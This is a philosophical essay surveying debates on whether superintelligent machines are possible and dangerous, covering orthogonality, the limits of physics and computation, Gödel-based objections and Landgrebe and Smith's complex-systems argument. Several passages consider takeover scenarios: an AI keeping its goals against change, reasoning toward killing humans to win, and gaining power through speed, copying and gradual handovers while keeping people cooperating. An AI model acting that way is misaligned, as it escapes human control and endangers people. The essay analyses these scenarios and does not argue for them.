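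Chilson and Schwitzgebel call artificial intelligence "strange" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people do not. An image classifier (a program that labels pictures) may be right about a huge range of photographs but fail on one altered in ways no human can detect. Critics have concluded from such failures that these systems never understood what they were labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, and nobody infers that people lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that humans cannot see.

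A single test is therefore weak evidence of overall ability. Among people, a high IQ score may go along with other abilities, but that is a correlation within one species, so a language model's high score is evidence only that it does well at IQ-style puzzles. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot but could still be very capable at other tasks. This weakens the case of both those who judge the field's progress by a single benchmark score and sceptics who collect absurd mistakes. Testing is still useful, because good results on many different tasks are better evidence of breadth than a good result on one.

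The lack of a single scale for intelligence does not rule out superintelligence, because it is often possible to rank one performer above another without such a scale. No formula settles whether a sprinter or a shot-putter is the better athlete, but an athlete who beats both at every event is better on any weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence relies on this kind of comparison, since it requires greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In a paper on the orthogonality thesis, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and says that increasing it means going up on at least one of them without going down on any other.

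Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that outperforms people at everything is less likely than one with superhuman strengths and some persistent deficits. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. That is plausible, but those advantages might not protect people. A machine that surpassed everyone at writing software, planning and persuasion would be formidable even if it could not fold a shirt. If machines' abilities are uneven, a machine with roughly human abilities may also never appear to serve as a sign that superintelligence is coming, a worry that Chilson and Schwitzgebel take from the philosopher Susan Schneider.

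The objection counts against forecasts that predict a date by extending a curve of "intelligence" beyond the human level. It also weakens Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If a machine redesigned itself to be better at designing machines, whether it also got better at diplomacy or biology would depend on how closely those abilities are connected in it.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

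Even if "more intelligent" makes sense, the argument about risk might use the word "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals that could go with great intelligence include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The argument's conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

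Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a different reading of "intelligence". The singularity claim requires general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If they are right, the argument is invalid, just as it would be invalid to reason that banks lend money and rivers have banks, so rivers have something that lends money.

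Müller and Cannon then try each sense of "intelligence" in both premises. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, has plenty of instrumental intelligence and threatens nobody, because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon consider this ability to move to a wider frame a mark of general intelligence. But people who can widen the frame can also ask whether a goal is worth having. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

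Müller and Cannon imagine an enormously improved AlphaGo that is supposed to be able to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They call the line between these two thoughts arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can see what is relevant would not see that reflecting on its goals is relevant too.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, since people can, and that it might sometimes do so, but he doubts that it would often change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips would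 result, and it would usually keep its current goal because switching would mean fewer. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine promising it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it changes its goal and threatening to destroy it otherwise. It would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to believe it. Greater intelligence makes a person less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", a Go-playing machine can consider the sentence "keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal" and correctly reject it.

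Häggström's reply defeats the charge of equivocation. Widening the frame is itself a way of finding means. The game-playing machine can work out that it needs electricity to win without considering whether winning is worthwhile. It may even be able to answer that question very well without the answer changing its goal, just as a successful swindler often understands very well what his victims consider fair and still cheats them. "Intelligence" can therefore mean skill at finding means across a very wide range of situations in both premises.

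This makes the argument valid without making the orthogonality thesis true. Häggström concedes that the thesis fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them acts on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it. But he admits that part of his reasoning is circular, because it assumes the stable final goals that the Tall Order would rule out. His account also fits a machine with one explicit goal better than it fits a trained network, in which nobody has written down a goal. He doubts whether even people have final goals. A machine with conflicting aims might revise them often.

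It would be rash to rely on reflection for safety, because people who think hard about their aims reach different conclusions, some of them terrible. Müller and Cannon's argument depends on reflection leading a machine to spare humanity, but they do not show that it would. They note that there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they do not endorse that view. They also say that they may be wrong and that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

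The orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent machine need not be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a machine is to have a bad goal. That likelihood depends on how people build the machines.

### From intelligence to power

The argument must still show that people could not stop a machine that thinks better than they do. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, accuses the field of simply assuming omnipotence. In the subtitle of his Journal of Cyber Policy article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

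The charge does apply to definitions of superintelligence, which cover cognitive performance but not factories, money or soldiers. How much power extra intelligence brings depends on the situation. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent, however clever. A perfect chess player with only a king will lose to a competent amateur with a king and queen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about surroundings, using the example of a language model on a server in a desert with no power source.

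Greater intelligence also can't always make up for missing information. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. More intelligence would not have helped, because nothing in the first twelve rounds revealed the danger.

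Defenders can answer that speed, copying and coordination might be enough for a machine to defeat people, even if it were not omnipotent and had no thoughts beyond human reach. A machine that was only as capable as a good engineer, but worked fifty times as fast, would finish a year's work in about a week. Training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, whereas a program can be copied as quickly as its files, given enough chips to run it. The copies start with the same knowledge, and each can pass on what it learns to the rest. Large organisations show how much coordination can achieve. The East India Company, for example, came to rule much of India, although its officers were no more intelligent than the people they governed.

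A system like this may be ordinary intelligence with better equipment, and not deserve the name "superintelligence", but people would have just as much trouble competing with it. The example of the East India Company supports the defenders by showing that power does not require superior minds. It also supports the critics, because the company's power came from ships, money, troops and local allies, all of which a machine would have to acquire.

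Thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of a task. If a project takes a hundred days, fifty of them spent thinking and fifty waiting for experiments, then thinking fifty times as fast cuts it to fifty-one days, not two. Running many copies of a program also has limits, because the copies are likely to share its blind spots. Ten thousand copies would then catch fewer of one another's mistakes than ten thousand people would, and an opponent who discovers one blind spot could use it against all of them.

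None of this rules out the slower route in Grace's fourth step, in which machines gradually accumulate wealth and power. They need not seize all of it, because companies and governments may hand over decisions that machines make faster and more cheaply, and each handover may be sensible on its own. For a long time, though, the machines would depend on people to run power stations and make chips. A machine with the goal of getting rid of people would have to keep them cooperating until it had replaced them, which would give them time to notice.

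## Does physics allow a machine to do what a brain does?

A machine that works as well as a good engineer, but fifty times as fast, is only worth worrying about if such a machine is possible. Defenders of the possibility claim often argue for it from physics:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. A universal computer can therefore simulate a human brain.
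4. A good enough simulation, connected to a keyboard or a robot, could do whatever intellectual work the brain does.

A universal computer is one that can run any program, as an ordinary laptop could with unlimited memory. The last step concerns only capability and leaves open whether the simulation would have experiences.

Even some of the firmest critics of machine thought accept that the brain is a physical system. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call their position a version of strict materialism and object only that nobody could obtain a usable model of a brain. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a computer can simulate any finite physical system, which people often support with a thesis about something else.

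### Procedures and physical systems

In 1936 Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what is now known as the Church-Turing thesis. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A method is effective if a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, following a finite list of exact instructions and reaching the answer in a finite number of steps without any insight. Long multiplication is an example.

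The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses that the thesis is about what a human clerk can compute. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing based his argument on that person's limits. A person can take in only so many symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. His argument does not imply that a Turing machine can reproduce a thunderstorm or a brain.

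John Searle denied that running a program is enough for understanding, but he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. Searle (2002) based this on Church's thesis, which he took to mean that a computer can simulate anything that somebody can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But whether the brain's operations amount to such a set of steps is the point in dispute. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) concludes that the thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain mental capacities. He regards that view as an empirical hypothesis.

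The gap matters because computers cannot work out everything. For example, no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, which would make the prediction wrong. If some process in the brain depended on an uncomputable function like this one, an ordinary computer could not reproduce the process exactly.

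Ruling this out requires a claim about nature. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could actually exist. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the machine from the system. Writers now often call this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, although it differs from what Church and Turing claimed.

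A Turing machine cannot meet Deutsch's standard if classical (pre-quantum) physics is true, because a classical object can be at any point along a line, and a line has more points than there are finite strings of symbols to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer on paper and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle if this machine does the simulating. His quantum computer can do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it computes the same functions on whole numbers.

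The principle is a conjecture, and Deutsch presented it as one. He wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists better understand the states and dynamics of the universe. As partial support he cited the theory of black holes, which, if it is right, limits the number of distinguishable states that anything inside a surface of area $A$ can have:

$$N = \exp\left(\frac{A c^3}{4 \hbar G}\right)$$

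Here $c$ is the speed of light, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. For a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, about the size of a head, $N$ is the number of states that about $1.7 \times 10^{68}$ bits can distinguish. This number is finite, as the argument requires, but the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms, so nobody could build a memory with that many bits. A real brain presumably has far fewer states than this upper bound.

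A weaker principle would be enough for the argument, namely that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis and says that it, too, is an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the ordinary wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that violates the thesis. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature. More recently, Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material in a family of idealised models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial. The result also doesn't show that a computer couldn't simulate such a material, because a computer can simulate a system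 step by step without being able to answer every question about what the system will eventually do.

These results make the principle less than certain, but they give little reason to doubt that a computer could do what a brain does. Brains are warm, so their molecules jostle at random, yet people can still think. Intelligence is therefore unlikely to depend on details much finer than that jostling, and a simulation could presumably leave them out.

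The simulation may not have to copy the brain's methods. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that AI researchers don't have to show that the brain is a computer, only that what it does is computable. A pocket calculator gets the right product without multiplying the way a person does. So an uncomputable process in the brain would block machine intelligence only if no computable process could achieve much the same results.

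Saying that a computer "can simulate" a brain also leaves out how much computation this would take. An ordinary computer needs about $2^n$ numbers to exactly describe $n$ interacting quantum particles with two possible states each. For 300 particles that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. A quantum computer could avoid this exponential growth, but it would still need the right equations and the brain's starting state. If the physical argument succeeds, it establishes the possibility claim for computers, but it hardly supports the reachability claim, because nobody is going to build an intelligent machine by simulating a brain particle by particle.

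### The existence argument

There is a simpler argument that doesn't involve computers. Brains are made of matter, so matter can be intelligent. If a "machine" is any physical thing that somebody could in principle make, an intelligent machine is possible unless a thing must have grown, rather than been built, to be intelligent.

The existence argument assumes materialism, but not the Church-Turing thesis or Deutsch's principle. Even if brains relied on physics that no computer could simulate, they would still be arrangements of matter that think. Someone who believes that a non-physical soul does the thinking can reject both the existence argument and the simulation argument. Alcohol and head injuries impair reasoning, which shows that the brain is involved, but a believer in souls can reply that the brain is only the soul's instrument.

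The existence argument rests on fewer assumptions, so it supports a weaker conclusion. It leaves open whether the machine could be a digital computer and whether people could build one. It also covers intelligence only up to the level of the most intelligent human brain. Claiming that machines could exceed that level requires a further reason, such as that a human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on the food its owner eats and assemble itself by growth, while an engineered machine does not. It would be surprising if the best design under those constraints were also the best without them, but this is a judgement about likelihood, not a proof.

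### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that people can do something that no computer can do comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving new theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

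1. Take any consistent formal system, S, that is strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, which amounts to "S does not prove this statement".
2. If S proved G, then G would be false, and S would contradict itself. Since S is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. That is what G states, so G is true.
4. A machine has a definite set of starting assumptions and a definite set of operations. Whatever it can produce as true therefore corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
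5. So for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a true statement G that it cannot produce as true.
6. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true.
7. No machine can therefore do everything that a mind can do.

One response is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine with its own G. The same happens if someone adds a rule that generates an endless series of such statements, because the enlarged machine still corresponds to a formal system.

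Step 6 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. Asserting G outright requires knowing that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person were a machine whose reasoning corresponded to S, she could not prove her own consistency either, and would have no better claim to know G than the machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers raised this problem, and Lucas discussed it in his original paper.

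Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw something. That is true, but it doesn't show that the beliefs left after these corrections are consistent. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to contain a contradiction. He also suggested that people have to assume that they are consistent in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the natural answer that people may need to assume this and still be wrong.

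The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a different objection, that writing down the G of a system requires understanding the system thoroughly. Logicians can do this for the simple systems in textbooks, but a system that matched a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could find its G. People could then be machines and be unable to find their own G. Lucas thought that other mathematicians, and computers, could help with the search.

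Whiteley parodied Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. This suggests that people, like machines, can be unable to consistently assert a particular sentence about themselves. Rapaport adds that a second computer could prove that the first computer's G was unprovable and recognise that it was true. He also reports that most logicians think Lucas's argument is wrong.

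More importantly for the debate about risk, the argument would establish little even if it were sound. Lucas expected people to build machines that could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and do some of these things better than human minds. He called the questions that defeat a machine "rather niggling". His conclusion is consistent with a machine that surpasses everyone at science, strategy and persuasion but cannot assert its own Gödel sentence.

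He allowed that a very complicated construction of "valves and relays" might stop being predictable from its parts and get the Gödel question right. People would then have created a mind and not a machine, he wrote, and there would be two ways of bringing new minds into the world: building them and having children. He therefore granted the possibility claim and objected only to calling the result a "machine".

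### Penrose's non-computable physics

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He reasoned that if mathematicians use their brains to do something uncomputable, then some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. Penrose thinks that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that these processes take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

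Penrose's argument requires a new, uncomputable physical law governing how quantum states collapse into definite ones, and neurons have to make use of that law. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because Deutsch's quantum computer exploits them fully and still computes no function that a Turing machine cannot. If biologists found such effects at work in neurons, brains might be harder to simulate, but they would not be uncomputable as a result.

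No experiment has established any of this, and many physicists doubt that delicate quantum states could last long enough in warm, wet tissue to affect thought. It is still unknown whether nature contains uncomputable processes. But Penrose's main reason for expecting one in the brain is the argument from Gödel's theorem, and without that argument there is little reason to prefer his proposal to ordinary neuroscience.

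Even if Penrose is right, the possibility claim still holds for other kinds of machine. Deutsch pointed out that if a physical system's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers who understood the new physics could try to build machines that use it. Those machines would not be digital computers, but that doesn't affect the question of whether a machine could outthink a government.

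### Is the human level close to a physical limit?

Physics might still allow machines to match people but not to go much further. The brain runs on only about 20 watts, and certain operations require a minimum amount of energy. If the brain were already working near that minimum, a machine could do more only by using more power.

The physicist Rolf Landauer identified the minimum in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics do not allow that loss of possibilities unless the surroundings become more disordered by at least as much, which means that the eraser has to release heat. The least heat it can release is

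$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly a warm room, this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A device running on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, could therefore erase up to about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of an earlier book by Landgrebe and Smith, mentions that the brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. If each synapse passes on ten signals a second, which is probably too many, the brain handles about $10^{15}$ signals a second. Landauer's limit would allow seven million erasures for each of them. A signal is not a bit, and a synapse may do something more complicated than pass one on. But even if every signal were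 equivalent to a thousand erasures, a machine using the same power could in principle do seven thousand times as much as the brain.

The same review says the Landauer limit "seems near", but that is hard to reconcile with the figures for brains, and chips still use thousands of times the minimum energy for an elementary operation. A machine can also use more than a brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The limit applies only to computation that erases information, and Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything along the way by working reversibly, keeping enough information to run each step backwards.

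Physics also allows signals much faster than the brain's. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels about 450 kilometres in that time. A machine that signalled with light could therefore be far larger than a head without signals taking longer to travel between its parts.

These figures show that human brains are not close to the physical limits on energy efficiency or signal speed, but they do not show that anybody can build something better. Landauer's limit applies to any erasure, useful or not, and a device that overwrote random digits $7 \times 10^{21}$ times a second would turn 20 watts of power into heat and do nothing useful. To make it intelligent, somebody would have to find out which operations it should perform, or find a procedure for discovering them, and neither can be derived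 from the laws of thermodynamics.

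## Is the mind too complex, or too dependent on a living body, to be reproduced in a computer?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever find the operations that would make a computer intelligent. Landgrebe runs an AI software company and trained in medicine and biochemistry, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in an October 2026 essay. Their argument depends on what mathematics can describe and doesn't assume a soul or undiscovered physics.

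### Complex systems

Their argument has five steps:

1. A computer runs algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. The only way to give a computer human-level intelligence is to reproduce the human mind in software, and for that engineers need a model that predicts how the mind behaves.
3. The mind, together with the body and its surroundings, is a complex system.
4. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
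5. Nobody can therefore give a computer human-level intelligence.

Faster chips would make no difference, because without the right model a computer has nothing useful to run.

"Complex" does not mean "complicated" here. A microchip has billions of transistors, but engineers can predict what it will do, so it is what Landgrebe and Smith call a logic system. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, draws seven features of complex systems from the book:

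- The system's boundaries, and the kinds of parts it has, change over time.
- How its parts interact depends on what they are, as with different proteins, and not only on general quantities such as mass and speed.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages do not predict its path.
- A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
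- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one.

Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand, so a model can be adequate for one task and useless for another. Meteorologists can warn ships about tomorrow's storm even though they cannot say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) argues that a machine can at best emulate part of the mind, as a forecast emulates part of the weather. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't obviously help their argument. A forecaster's model is more accurate than any sailor looking at the sky, and a partial emulation of a mind might likewise outperform people at whatever it covered.

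### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all the histories that the process could have:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Here $X(t)$ is the quantity of interest at time $t$, and $E[X]$ is its average over the possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who roll it once each will both get an average close to 3.5.

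In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, or the average over time does not exist. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The average multiplier is $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps playing wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss leave her with $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of what she had. Her wealth is therefore multiplied by about $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

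After 100 rounds the mean wealth is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131 times the stake. The median is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so the median player has about half a penny for every pound she staked. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and only about 14 in 100 players get them. The mean is so high because a few players win enormous amounts. Someone who wins 70 of the 100 rounds has about 470,000 times her stake.

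Landgrebe and Smith think that non-ergodicity undermines machine learning. Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on $n$ emails that people have already sorted. Her measure of success is the empirical risk, the average error on those examples:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

In this formula $x_1$ is the first email, $y_1$ is its correct label, $f(x_1)$ is the filter's answer, and the loss $\ell$ is, for example, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A filter that gets 20 emails wrong out of 1,000 has an empirical risk of 0.02. What the developer cares about is the true risk, the error to expect on emails in general:

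$$R(f) = E_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the emails come from describes how likely each kind of email is. The empirical risk is a good guide to the true risk if the sample is large enough and future emails come from the same distribution. If spammers change their methods, the filter's 0.02 is no longer a reliable guide to its errors on new emails. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so that the world a machine has to work in always differs from the data it learned from.

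But a process can be non-ergodic even if its rules never change, as Peters's gamble is. A program with data from a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and their probabilities, and those estimates would still apply to the next round. It could also work with the logarithm of wealth, which changes by an average of about −0.053 per round, whether one follows a single player for a long time or averages across many players.

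Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and answer that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. That claim is much stronger than non-ergodicity and does not follow from it. Human affairs change all the time, but much in them recurs, including grammar, arithmetic and the way glass breaks. If nothing recurred, people could not learn from experience either.

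They also say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. On this account, the brain is a physical system that copes with a complex environment nobody can model. If a brain can do that without an adequate model, it is unclear why a machine would need one.

### Three objections to the argument from physics

According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain, however complex. Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. First, they say the principle is only a conjecture, and physics has good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, they say a simulation requires equations and a starting state, which nobody can obtain for a brain that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Third,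 they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

The objection about a single history is weak, because a living person is also one history of a non-ergodic system and can't predict an open environment either. A simulation that did exactly as well as she does would be just as intelligent.

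Some defenders rely instead on a theorem about neural networks. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the outputs) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training may never find that network, and that the theorem applies to a fixed function, while people's circumstances and responses keep changing. They are right that the theorem doesn't show that anybody can build an intelligent machine, but they accept that it shows networks have enough capacity to represent the function, which leaves only the question of how to find the right network.

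### What kind of impossibility?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Smith's Buffalo colleague Rapaport (2023) grants for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system. He then distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems (the "epistemic cannot") from the claim that no mathematics ever could (the "logical cannot").

Landgrebe and Smith assert that AGI is logically impossible. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine and to a program that could predict, for every program, whether it will stop, which has been proved impossible. Rapaport objects that they have no such proof for complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith describe research projects that have failed or that they expect to fail, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a large enough revolution in mathematics. Before Newton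 and Leibniz invented calculus, someone could have cited equally distinguished people against the prospect of a mathematics of continuous change.

This defeats the claim of mathematical impossibility, but the argument still has some value. If capable people have tried for generations to model turbulence or the economy with limited success, that is some evidence that a model of the mind is a long way off. It counts against the reachability claim, and much more weakly against the possibility claim. The strength of this evidence also depends on whether anyone needs such a model.

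Rapaport doubts this as well. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith are asking for a perfect emulation when a rough one would do, like arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. A defender can answer that the argument doesn't depend on perfection, since nobody has even the beginnings of a model of how a parrot solves an unfamiliar problem. That is a fair answer if building an intelligence requires modeling an existing one.

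Simon gives a reason to think that the mind's complexity doesn't rule out machine intelligence. He distinguishes between copying a particular system and making another of the same type. Nobody can model a hurricane now at sea well enough to predict the minute of its landfall, but scientists can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, someone who wants to live on as a computer program may need a copy of her own brain, but an AI developer needs only a system with human-level intelligence, which need not resemble any particular person or even be as complex as one.

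Simon also questions whether people cope with complex systems as well as the argument assumes. Individuals do not cope well with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and when they do, they often rely on computer models, which are flawed. If flawed models are good enough for coping, an AI system could use them too. If they are not, people cannot cope either, so coping is not a requirement for human-level intelligence.

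One could still argue that only a complex system can be intelligent, even if it isn't a copy of a brain. Simon replies that computers can already run systems with many of the seven features. For example, a neural network's parameters change throughout its training, and the training is non-ergodic because it can get stuck in different places depending on where it started. Landgrebe and Smith would still call the network a logic system because it runs on a computer. But if running on a computer is enough to make something a logic system, the seven features no longer determine what counts as one.

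### Building without a model

Engineers often build things they cannot fully describe. In a mostly admiring review of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) mentions programs that rewrite themselves while they run. No general method can predict what such programs will do, yet an ordinary computer can run them.

The word "model" is ambiguous, as large language models show. Every trained network is a mathematical model in the sense that it consists of numbers and operations that a computer can carry out, and step 1 requires only that. In step 4, the model that seems out of reach is a theory of the mind that somebody could use to predict its behaviour. Nobody had such a theory of conversation when developers trained the first chatbots based on language models. The developers had a theory of how to adjust weights to reduce errors, and those adjustments produced the network.

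Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that optimisation yields "huge implicit models" but deny that these can capture a complex system as a whole. That claim does not follow from the difficulty of writing down equations. Testing it requires looking at what trained networks can do.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AGI requires mastering human dialogue, which a machine could never do. They reasoned that dialogue does not meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for anyone to collect enough data, and that much of what people mean never appears in their words. By their own test, a machine would have to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without its user having to make special efforts. As evidence of how far away that was, they cited GPT-2, a language model that had correctly answered only 4.1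 per cent of the questions in one benchmark. They called the idea that language would emerge from more storage and computing power "a product of magical thinking".

Developers then tried more or less that, training the same general kind of model on far more text with far more computing power, then on human feedback. The resulting chatbots now hold typed conversations on almost any subject. In 2023 Rapaport already thought that ChatGPT's responses arguably suited a conversation as a whole, although he denied that it understood them.

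One of the 2019 objections was that dialogue lacks the Markov property, meaning that its next step does not depend only on its present state. People refer back to things they said ten minutes earlier, so the last sentence is not enough to predict the next one. This is true, but a language model computes each token from the preceding text, often many thousands of words of it, so it can respond to a remark from the start of the conversation.

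Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chatbots have not mastered dialogue "in its full generality". Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, takes an example from their book. How long a speaker should pause depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's standing, and on whether that person has just looked at their phone. Chatbots probably still handle such things worse than people do, but they converse well enough to cast doubt on the argument. Either a machine can converse widely without an adequate model of dialogue, in which case other kinds of intelligence might not need an adequate model either, or training can produce an adequate model, in which case step 4 has at least one exception.

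Driving is a harder test, because the surroundings react. As Saba explains the book's view, no amount of data is enough to train autonomous vehicles, since the vehicles' own behaviour might change how everybody drives. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

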